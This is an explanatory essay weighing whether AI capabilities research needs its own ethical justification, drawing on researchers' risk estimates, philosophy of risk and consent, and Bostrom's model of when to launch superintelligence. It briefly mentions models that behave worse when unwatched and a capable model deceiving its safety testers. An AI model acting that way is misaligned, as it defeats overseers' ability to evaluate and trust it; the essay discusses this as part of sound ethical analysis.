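# Does AI capabilities research need an ethical justification of its own?

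## What is being asked, and what counts as capabilities research?

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. Most of the technical work at the leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is capabilities research. People defend it much as they defend other science and engineering, on the grounds that it is interesting, is useful and makes money. The ethical question is whether those reasons are enough when some of the people doing the work believe its products could kill everyone.

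Suppose a researcher at one of these companies finds a way to train large models at half the usual cost. She likes the problem and has no safety purpose in mind. Her employer can now build a stronger model for the same money, and so can its competitors if she publishes the method. Her work harms nobody right away, but it brings stronger AI systems somewhat closer for everyone, including people who have never heard of her and might have said no if asked.

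She may owe those people nothing. Engineers make processes cheaper all the time, and a chemist who halves the cost of a catalyst does not justify it to the public. Or she may need a good reason for her work, even if she never states it. Or she may owe them the reason itself, stated where others can examine it and object. Someone who has privately concluded that her work does more good than harm has not yet given anyone a justification, and people who agree that she needs a good reason may still disagree about whether anybody else is entitled to hear it.

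Real researchers have been in similar situations to hers. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long and costly first stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before around 2030.

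### Capabilities, safety and the work in between

Capabilities research is defined by its effect on AI systems, whatever the researcher intended. Safety research is usually defined by its main aim, which is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through accident, misuse, or loss of human control. A single project can therefore be both, since a researcher may try to make AI safer but mainly make it more capable.

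The discovery of scaling laws is a clear case of capabilities research. Scaling laws describe the regular patterns in how language models improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thinks he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to recognise them, in 2019 and 2020. The laws let a company predict roughly what it would gain from a larger model, which gave it a reason to pay for one.

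A clear case of safety research is a test that shows whether a model behaves worse when it has cues that nobody is watching. The test helps developers decide how far to trust the model, without adding to what the model can do.

Training on human ratings is a mixed case. People compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work because the method offered a way to make models do what people want. It also turned erratic text generators into assistants that companies could sell. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay that opposes even safety work inside the leading companies, argues, among other things, that techniques for inspecting models and aligning them with people's intentions also help engineers build more useful products. Some critics doubt that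 anyone can keep safety and capabilities research apart for long.

The dispute is mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning systems usable for a wide range of tasks, such as a language model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers chemistry questions. Improving a program that only reads mammograms is also capabilities research by the definition above, but the program's uses are easy to foresee and few people would ask for a special defence of the work. Making a general-purpose system stronger improves it at many things at once, including some that nobody had in mind. The cheaper training method belongs in this category because it works for whatever the next large model turns out to be good at.

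### Two questions in one

People who ask whether capabilities research needs a justification of its own may want to know whether it can be acceptable without a safety rationale. A safety rationale is the claim that a piece of capabilities research is worth doing because it lowers the overall risk from AI, for instance because a careful company has to build powerful systems to learn how to control them. The researcher with the cheaper method makes no such claim, so if her work is acceptable, it must be for other reasons, such as the good that stronger systems may do or a general freedom to inquire.

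But the same words can also be used to ask whether work that has a safety rationale, or whose product is safe, still needs a further justification. A sincere rationale may be mistaken, and a correct one may be too weak if the gain in safety is small compared with the risk the work adds. A safe product can also leave people worse off. The title of *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises both this worry and the worry about safety, and its notes cite the collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. A machine that proves theorems without error does not fail by the standards of safety research, but a mathematician who has spent twenty years learning to prove them might still want to know why somebody built it.

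Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone can consistently think that the cheaper training method is fine as it stands, and also that a company trying to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) owes the public a justification, however good its safety team is. Someone else can consistently think that only a safety rationale could excuse such work, and that a sound one excuses it completely.

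### Who is being judged

The researcher, her employer and her profession need to be judged separately because they control different things. The researcher controls her own labour and can leave, but the company decides which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. The research field influences its members through what supervisors teach, what reviewers ask of a paper and what colleagues consider odd to bring up. A careful person can work for a careless company, and a field can run a serious risk even if no single member adds much to it.

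People who allocate responsibility for AI risks tend to have organisations in mind. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. That leaves open what an employee of such a developer should do. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, asked people whose work it respects whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances capabilities. It published eleven unsigned replies in *Anonymous advice*, presenting them as a reasonable picture of the range of informed opinion.

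For the person, the company or the field, the verdict may be that the work is permissible, permissible under conditions, or wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, judges work at the leading companies to be wrong and calls it "net irresponsible". It argues that no company has outlined a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. A conditional verdict on the cheaper training method might be that the work is acceptable if the company keeps the method to itself until outsiders have tested the models it makes possible. Somebody has to check that such conditions are met, so a person who reaches a conditional verdict has usually accepted that the researcher or her employer must explain the work to someone.

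### How large the people doing the work think the risk is

The question is a practical one because many AI developers do not think their work is harmless. A much-repeated figure is Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives as his estimate of "a catastrophic outcome" and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes in a list of individual estimates. His remarks on particular dates were less precise than this range suggests. In July 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. He disliked the term, but answered that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). "Go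 wrong" and "really, really badly" are vague, and could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship, or perhaps something less severe.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

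The notes to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* include higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent, with no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates differ in the outcome, the period and the assumptions about how others will behave, so their average would mean very little.

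Some sceptics regard all this as salesmanship. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and making a product sound frightening also makes it sound powerful. The suspicion is reasonable about executives, but it does little to explain why researchers with no such shares to sell, many of them at universities, give similar answers.

The broadest evidence on that wider group comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the findings, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people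 it had invited by mistake.

For the central question, respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round, and the organisation keeps its questions almost identical from year to year. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Other respondents were randomly given versions that specified either a failure to control AI or a limit of one hundred years. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

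With a 10 per cent response rate, these numbers could be skewed if frightened people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts has a fairly good reply, at least for the 2023 round. Its invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for extinction alone. Answers also depend heavily on phrasing. In the latest survey, respondents' median date for an even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while their median date for an even chance that every occupation could be automated was 2098. AI Impacts also discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues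 in which people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found such an effect and doubts that it generalises. That may be right, but the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is still too small to rely on.

Researchers at the leading companies, whose work is most in dispute, are probably under-represented in the sample too, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published. The survey still supports a more modest finding, that a large share of published AI researchers do not regard the chance of a disaster on this scale as negligible. They do not necessarily condemn the work. When asked what pace of development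 would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

These figures also all cover AI as a whole. Nobody has estimated how much one cheaper training method adds to the total, though the amount is presumably tiny. A company that trains the largest models cannot so easily claim that its contribution is tiny.

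### Researchers who think the risk negligible

A sizeable minority sees no such danger. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lowest quarter of answers to the December 2024 survey were 1 per cent or below. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known AI researchers, calls any number a guess but, as quoted by Axios, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01 per cent. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since people can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about other things.

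For someone who shares LeCun's view, capabilities research needs little ethical justification of its own. The researcher with the cheaper training method is doing ordinary engineering, and like any engineer she should report her results honestly and give some thought to misuse and to the people whose jobs may change. But a chance of just under 0.01 per cent that eight billion people die still means nearly 800,000 expected deaths, so anyone who thinks the research needs no justification of its own at all needs a much smaller number or a reason to reject the arithmetic.

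Doubting the numbers is different from LeCun's position and has different implications. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", in a report Prothom Alo published as *Doomsday tech*. He also thinks the situation is controllable, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, agrees that anyone offering such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", but still offers 10 to 20 per cent. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the danger before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought it low, and a third group said too little is known to give any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.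 Those who decline to estimate the risk have not found it to be small and have no figure to offer the people exposed to it, so they cannot use LeCun's answer to excuse researchers from giving reasons.

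## Does research that puts other people at risk need a justification?

Scientists seldom ask the public for permission to do their research, and many of them think they shouldn't have to. They think a scientist must follow some ordinary rules, such as not experimenting on people without their agreement, but doesn't have to answer to anyone for what others do with her results. If they are right, and if AI research is the kind of science they have in mind, the researcher with the cheaper training method can publish it without justifying her decision to anyone.

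### The case for free inquiry

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate who had contributed to the atomic bomb project, gave a well-known defence of this view in 1947, when many physicists felt guilty about the bomb. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything people are capable of, so scientists can "accept no handicaps", and artificial limits on their tools or subject matter are "unthinkable". Time magazine quoted him in 1948 as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God."

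Jalloh (2024) explains in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* that Bridgman's argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, knowledge is worth more than anything else, so no harm can outweigh a discovery. Hardly anyone defends this version. In the weak version, other things may matter more than knowledge, but holding scientists responsible for how their results are used would hamper science so badly that everyone would be worse off.

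Bridgman also thought that scientific results are neutral between good and bad uses. In a 1957 lecture, *Some of the Broader Implications of Science*, he said that technology gives people more power over their surroundings and over one another, and that society decides whether the use is "beneficent or harmful". On this view, the user is to blame for a harmful use.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was much less at ease about it than Bridgman but reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Oppenheimer (1948) argued in *Physics in the Contemporary World* that scientists cannot tell what their research will eventually produce for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought it had never achieved much and never would. In practice,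 he thought, it amounted to little more than telling learned people to feel "properly uncomfortable".

The mathematician Jacob Bronowski also made a democratic argument in his 1956 essay *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*. He wrote that people who tell scientists "you should not have invented this" are asking them to make decisions that belong to the nation. He thought the only scientist who had ever made such a decision on his own was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and that nobody admired Fuchs for it.

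Bronowski's argument for free inquiry has an obvious gap, so I would not call it the best I have found, but it avoids claiming that knowledge matters more than lives.

The argument rests on the unsupported assumption that the nation really does decide. If scientists leave the decision to the public and the public never gets to make it, the work goes ahead by default.

### Recklessness and negligence

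In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) answers Bridgman by asking what could excuse a scientist from duties that everyone else has. She borrows two definitions from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she creates one unknowingly but through her own fault. For example, someone who burns the brush off a dry field is negligent if she doesn't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if she sees the danger and lights it anyway. Both standards allow some risks. Speeding through a city is justified to get an injured person to hospital, but not for fun.

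Some jobs release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but Douglas thinks this is acceptable only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the job of thinking about the consequences that scientists ignore. Society could appoint overseers to do it, but choices with social consequences come up throughout a research project, often in the details of its methods. The overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it. Scientists would then lose the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect, so if they want to keep it, they have to think about the consequences themselves.

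Douglas also replies to the strong version of Bridgman's argument. If knowledge outranked everything else, parents would hand over their children for chemical testing, because controlled human tests may be the only way to learn fully how chemicals affect people.

She answers Oppenheimer that scientists are responsible for what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen, not for everything that happens. What was foreseeable may even be easier to establish for scientists than for other people, because they work in close communities and routinely discuss what their results could lead to. A researcher who tells a funder that her method could transform medicine can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen its uses.

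Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply the same standard to companies whose civilian AI is used in war. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You are not to blame for the death if you have never heard of the machine, but someone who throws a rock at a person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. They consider military use of civilian AI foreseeable, like the harm from the rock, and they give a real example. The defence contractor Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open-source language model from EleutherAI, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that anyone had designed the model for war.

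Makers of hammers and steel can also foresee that somebody will misuse their products, so work is not wrong just because its misuse is foreseeable. But makers who can foresee misuse cannot use ignorance as an excuse, and they have to compare the likely harm with the likely good, which is quick to do for hammers.

Oppenheimer's argument is weakest for researchers who have estimated the danger. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction has foreseen the harm, even if she cannot say how it would come about. By Douglas's definitions, she is reckless if her work adds unreasonably to that risk. A colleague who agrees with LeCun that the danger is negligible does not knowingly create such a risk, so he is not reckless, but he may be negligent if he reached his opinion carelessly.

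Bridgman himself observed in the 1957 lecture that the time between a discovery and its application was getting shorter, because more people worked on applications and competed harder to be first. A shorter gap makes applications easier to foresee. In commercial AI, the person who makes the discovery often works for the company that will apply it.

Jalloh defends a more careful version of Bridgman's position, in which science is an individual's commitment to intellectual integrity and only the values that belong to that commitment should count for a scientist acting as a scientist. The position is right that a physicist should not reject a true result because bomb-makers could use it, but it is less helpful in deciding which experiments to run. Training a large model affects other people, and they have little reason to care whether the person who trained it was acting as a scientist or as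 a citizen.

Douglas thinks most research should continue, sometimes with changes to how scientists carry it out, and she stresses how hard it is to justify banning the pursuit of any particular knowledge. Philip Kitcher describes a rare exception in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He takes from John Stuart Mill the idea that free inquiry matters because it helps people work out and pursue their own idea of a good life. Some research makes this harder for people who are already badly off. His example is research into whether a disadvantaged group has less natural ability than others. Prejudiced readers would treat weak evidence of a difference as strong, and the group would suffer for it, while evidence of no difference would do the group little good. Kitcher thinks scientists should stay away from such work under those conditions, but he opposes a legal ban because it could make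 the forbidden conclusion look true.

Kitcher's reasoning applies to AI with some force, because people killed by AI cannot pursue any idea of a good life. But in his example the harm comes from what people believe after reading the results, whereas the feared harm from AI comes mainly from the systems themselves.

### Does the free-inquiry defence cover AI?

Most scientists find the things they study, but AI scientists build them, and other people can then use them. Shevlane makes this point in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work. He says the field's overarching question is how to build better AI systems. In a typical project, researchers change something about how a model learns, train it, compare it with similar models on standard tasks and write a paper. They treat their code much as a biologist treats a lab notebook, and put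 it online so others can check the result. They often put the trained model online too, because the best description of the model is the model itself.

AI systems have what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as objects of scientific knowledge even though they are also potentially hazardous machines. Reviewers at AI conferences have traditionally judged papers on scientific merit. Once a paper is published, its authors have no right under the conference system to stop anyone from using the ideas, and can insist only on a citation. This system is sensible for sharing photographs of a new beetle species, but harder to defend for a machine that anyone can download, modify and run.

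Bridgman's defenders could reply that building things is often part of finding things out. Chemists make new compounds to study them, and nobody could have learned how a very large language model behaves without training one. That is true, but it only justifies building what is needed to answer the research question, under conditions that keep it contained. For example, a chemist who makes a nerve agent to study it does not gain the right to distribute it.

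The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret and sell access to their models. This makes their work harder to copy and also makes it look less like free inquiry. Bridgman distrusted science that depended on the approval of governments or private funders, and he bristled when a naval captain asked him to sign a secrecy oath after the First World War.

An employee who improves a model her company has chosen to build, and who is not allowed to publish what she learns, is very different from his independent scientist. Her company's freedom is closer to the freedom to do business, which has never included endangering other people without a good reason.

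The cheaper training method is a harder case. It is an idea she could write down in a few pages, and talking about it hurts nobody. A theorist who wants to know why training works at all has an even better claim to Bridgman's protection. But the cheaper method is mainly useful for building stronger models, as the researcher and her employer both know, so calling it knowledge does not settle whether she should develop and publish it.

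### When may one person put another at risk?

If AI researchers have the ordinary duty not to impose unreasonable risks, they need some idea of which risks are reasonable. An absolute right against any risk from other people would be too strict, because it would make it wrong to drive a car. It would even make it wrong to cross the street, which, as Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. Considering only the total of harms and benefits would be too permissive, because people could then put a few others in serious danger whenever enough bystanders gained a little.

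In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that strong enough reasons can override this right. The person who creates the risk has to supply those reasons, and a benefit to somebody else is not normally enough. Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

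Driving usually passes this test. Other drivers and I put each other in some danger, and most of us are better off than we would be without cars. The dash to the hospital may pass it too. The pedestrians gain nothing from that journey, but any of them could be the injured passenger next time.

AI has more trouble passing Hansson's test. Its supporters can say that everyone will gain from better medicine and cheaper goods, and large, widely shared gains would count in its favour. But drivers put each other at risk, whereas a farmer in Bangladesh imposes no AI risk on a researcher in San Francisco. He also has no influence over what she builds and may be among the last to benefit. The test requires that he himself benefit on balance, and profits for her company's shareholders do not help to show that he does.

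Hansson's test also helps with the problem of small contributions, because it applies to the system of risk-taking. The cheaper training method adds very little to the total risk, as does almost everything else that any one researcher does. If researchers could each say that their own part was too small to need defending, nobody would ever have to defend the whole. A driver need not justify every trip to the shops, because licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance help to make driving acceptable in general. If a similar system existed for AI research, a researcher would mostly have to show that she worked within it.

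### Could people consent to the risk?

Consent is the most familiar way to make a risk acceptable. Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the annoyed driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would say no.

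Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, the stakes were far larger than in the taxi, and Altman had not asked the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint. But the larger stakes don't strengthen it by themselves, because the possible benefits of AI are also much larger than saving five minutes. If one of the passengers were dying and the hospital lay across the bridge, the family might tell the driver to jump. The lack of permission is a stronger reason for restraint, because even then the driver would have to ask.

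It is unclear how anyone could ask eight billion people for their consent. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse, and the doctor must then stop. If everyone affected by a large engineering project had this right, a single refusal would block it, and there would be almost no railways, dams or power stations. Häggström cites Hansson's view that anything weaker is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". So nearly every large project can go ahead only without the informed consent of some of the people affected.

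Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raises the same difficulty, and Häggström considers it perhaps the closest parallel to superhuman AI. He cites Pak-Hang Wong's 2016 article *Consenting to geoengineering*, on how far consent can apply to geoengineering. If a government cooled the planet by scattering reflective particles high in the atmosphere, nobody could opt out. Consent to AI is hard to infer either from people's use of the technology or from what they would agree to if they were well informed and reasonable. A person who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to the creation of superintelligence, and the two sides dispute what reasonable people would agree to.

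As a substitute, Häggström proposes collective consent through democracy. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and he says neither condition holds. He wants this consent even if AI turns out to be safe, because success would still transform work and most other parts of life. His proposal fits well with Bronowski's argument. If the nation should decide whether scientists withhold an invention, it should presumably also decide whether they build one that could kill everybody.

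Even a free and well-informed vote would leave problems. The leading companies are mostly American, but the danger is global, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of Nigerians. A majority may also approve a risk that a minority has good reason to refuse. Bridgman worried about this in his 1957 lecture and called for a new ethics to govern how majorities use their power over individuals. A vote would still be better than the present arrangement, in which a few companies decide. An elected government that has not yet considered a question has not approved anything, even if the companies can say that it has allowed their work. Shevlane expects regulation to come only after the most important questions have been answered, if the current course continues.

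Opinion surveys suggest that most British and American voters might support restrictions on AI development. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Time reported that 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

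Both sponsors wanted results like these, and wording such as "proven safe" makes people more likely to agree. The American figure also combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof with people who would never accept it. Most respondents had probably not thought much about the subject, and they might answer differently after hearing about possible cures for their own illnesses. The surveys are therefore no substitute for a democratic decision, but they make it hard to claim that the public has quietly agreed to the risk.

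### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is poor, it matters a great deal who has to produce it. At present a company may generally go ahead unless somebody shows that its work is too dangerous. Häggström wants to reverse this and require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Klotz (2026) reaches a similar position in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* through the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to put off protecting against it. He thinks the principle allows people to build AI with general intelligence, but only if they show that they can manage the risks.

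Klotz argues, in part, that general intelligence has a poor record in nature. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy themselves. One intelligent species is very little evidence, and horseshoe crabs have never had the means to destroy themselves. But Klotz's view about who bears the burden of proof doesn't depend on this comparison. It requires only that the harm could be irreversible and that the people exposed to it did not choose it.

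A common objection is that caution can also harm people, since some die waiting for a delayed medicine that could have saved them. This is a good reason to weigh the harms of delay, which depend on how large the benefits of AI are. But it does not show that the developer should be the one to weigh them, especially when the developer stands to make a fortune.

A more serious difficulty is that the standard may be impossible to meet. Häggström argues that the safety tests companies run on new models cannot prove that a model is safe, because testing cannot cover every situation the model will encounter, a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers, and the testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe. If he is right, a duty to prove safety amounts, for now, to a ban on the most capable systems. Häggström accepts something close to this, since he concludes that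 the leading companies' work is morally impermissible. Anyone who wants the work to continue under conditions has to say what evidence short of proof would be enough.

Drug regulation is a partial precedent. A company must persuade a regulator that a new drug is acceptably safe before selling it, and the regulator accepts evidence from trials without demanding certainty. But a drug trial endangers a limited number of volunteers, while testing an AI model that could escape its testers' control endangers everyone else. The developer of such a model would need to make the case for its safety before training it, which is earlier than Häggström demands.

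It would also have to set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his own limit at a 2 per cent chance that continued AI development causes human extinction, a figure Häggström discusses. Some people would find that shockingly high even for AI as a whole. Applying the same limit to each new model would allow a much higher total risk, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

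An individual researcher cannot prove any of this alone, and it would be unfair to ask her to. She can reasonably show that she has thought about the foreseeable uses of her work and done what she can about the bad ones. For harmful uses in conflicts, Trusilo and Danks recommend that developers test their systems from several perspectives, put digital watermarks in the models, and monitor and report how people use them. They think such steps, done with reasonable diligence, would largely meet a developer's obligations. But the steps would do little about a model that nobody can control. For that danger, the researcher depends on the case her employer can make, which she can at least ask to see before she hands over the cheaper method.

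## Do the expected benefits justify more capable AI?

The researcher with the cheaper training method could defend it without mentioning safety. Stronger AI may cure diseases and make people richer, and the sooner it arrives, the more people will live to enjoy it. Her method halves the cost of training, and one hour is a modest estimate of how much sooner it might bring a safe superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, so if that superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, arriving an hour earlier would save about 7,000 people.

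She does not know that the system would be safe or that it could save anyone. But to answer her, her critics have to show that the benefits are too small or too uncertain, that they would go to the wrong people, or that there is a safer way to get them. Pointing to the danger is not enough, because people accept dangerous operations when the alternative is worse.

### What AI might do for people

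Amodei gave a well-known account of the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its central idea, according to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei calls the system that would do this a "country of geniuses in a data center" and thinks it might arrive as early as late 2026, or a few years later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that more capable AI might let doctors regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, remove every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restore old people to youthful health. He also expects AI to create great wealth and to give advice that could help governments avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons.

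The mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are some evidence that AI can do original research. They are weaker evidence of what it can do in medicine, because a new drug needs years of trials in people, while mathematicians can check a proof without experiments. Bostrom himself expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, since new treatments must go through trials and then reach enough patients to change those rates.

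### A bet on 1,400 years

Bostrom's paper surprised readers who knew him for his warnings about human extinction, a danger he still takes seriously. He compares human mortality to a condition that will kill the patient if untreated, and building superintelligence to risky surgery for it.

Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any given year. If superintelligence gave everyone that death rate permanently, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. People would still die in accidents, but not of old age. Let x be the probability that launching the superintelligence kills everybody. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

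The threshold is lower if the benefits are more modest. If life expectancy rose from 40 years to only 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. That is still above the 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe that Amodei has given. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

In this calculation, a launch can raise life expectancy even if the treatment is unlikely to work or to reach the farmer in Bangladesh. With a 10 per cent risk of universal death, it does so if surviving the launch gives a person about a 1 in 300 chance of living the 1,400 years.

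People should be suspicious of an argument that needs such slim odds. It works because nearly all the benefit comes from living for centuries, which nobody has done, and because the calculation counts the 1,390th year as much as the next one. Bostrom drops this equal weighting in later versions of his model. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. Under his formula, the threshold then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, and the sceptic's 1 in 300 becomes about 1 in 7.

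### How long is it worth waiting?

Besides launching now or never, developers could launch later. If safety research makes the system less dangerous every year, waiting may be better, but people will die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that before the launch everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years, and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year.

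If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses only 1.25, so the best delay is 9.4 years.

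In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. Someone who accepted the model and put the risk at 10 per cent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, would launch as soon as the system existed.

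An early launch is also better in the model when safety work progresses very slowly. If that work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that the best choice in the model is to launch at a risk of 69 per cent. The longest delays come when the risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row adds an assumption to the row above it.

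| Assumptions | 20% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

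Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain much more than it reduces the weight of dying soon. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

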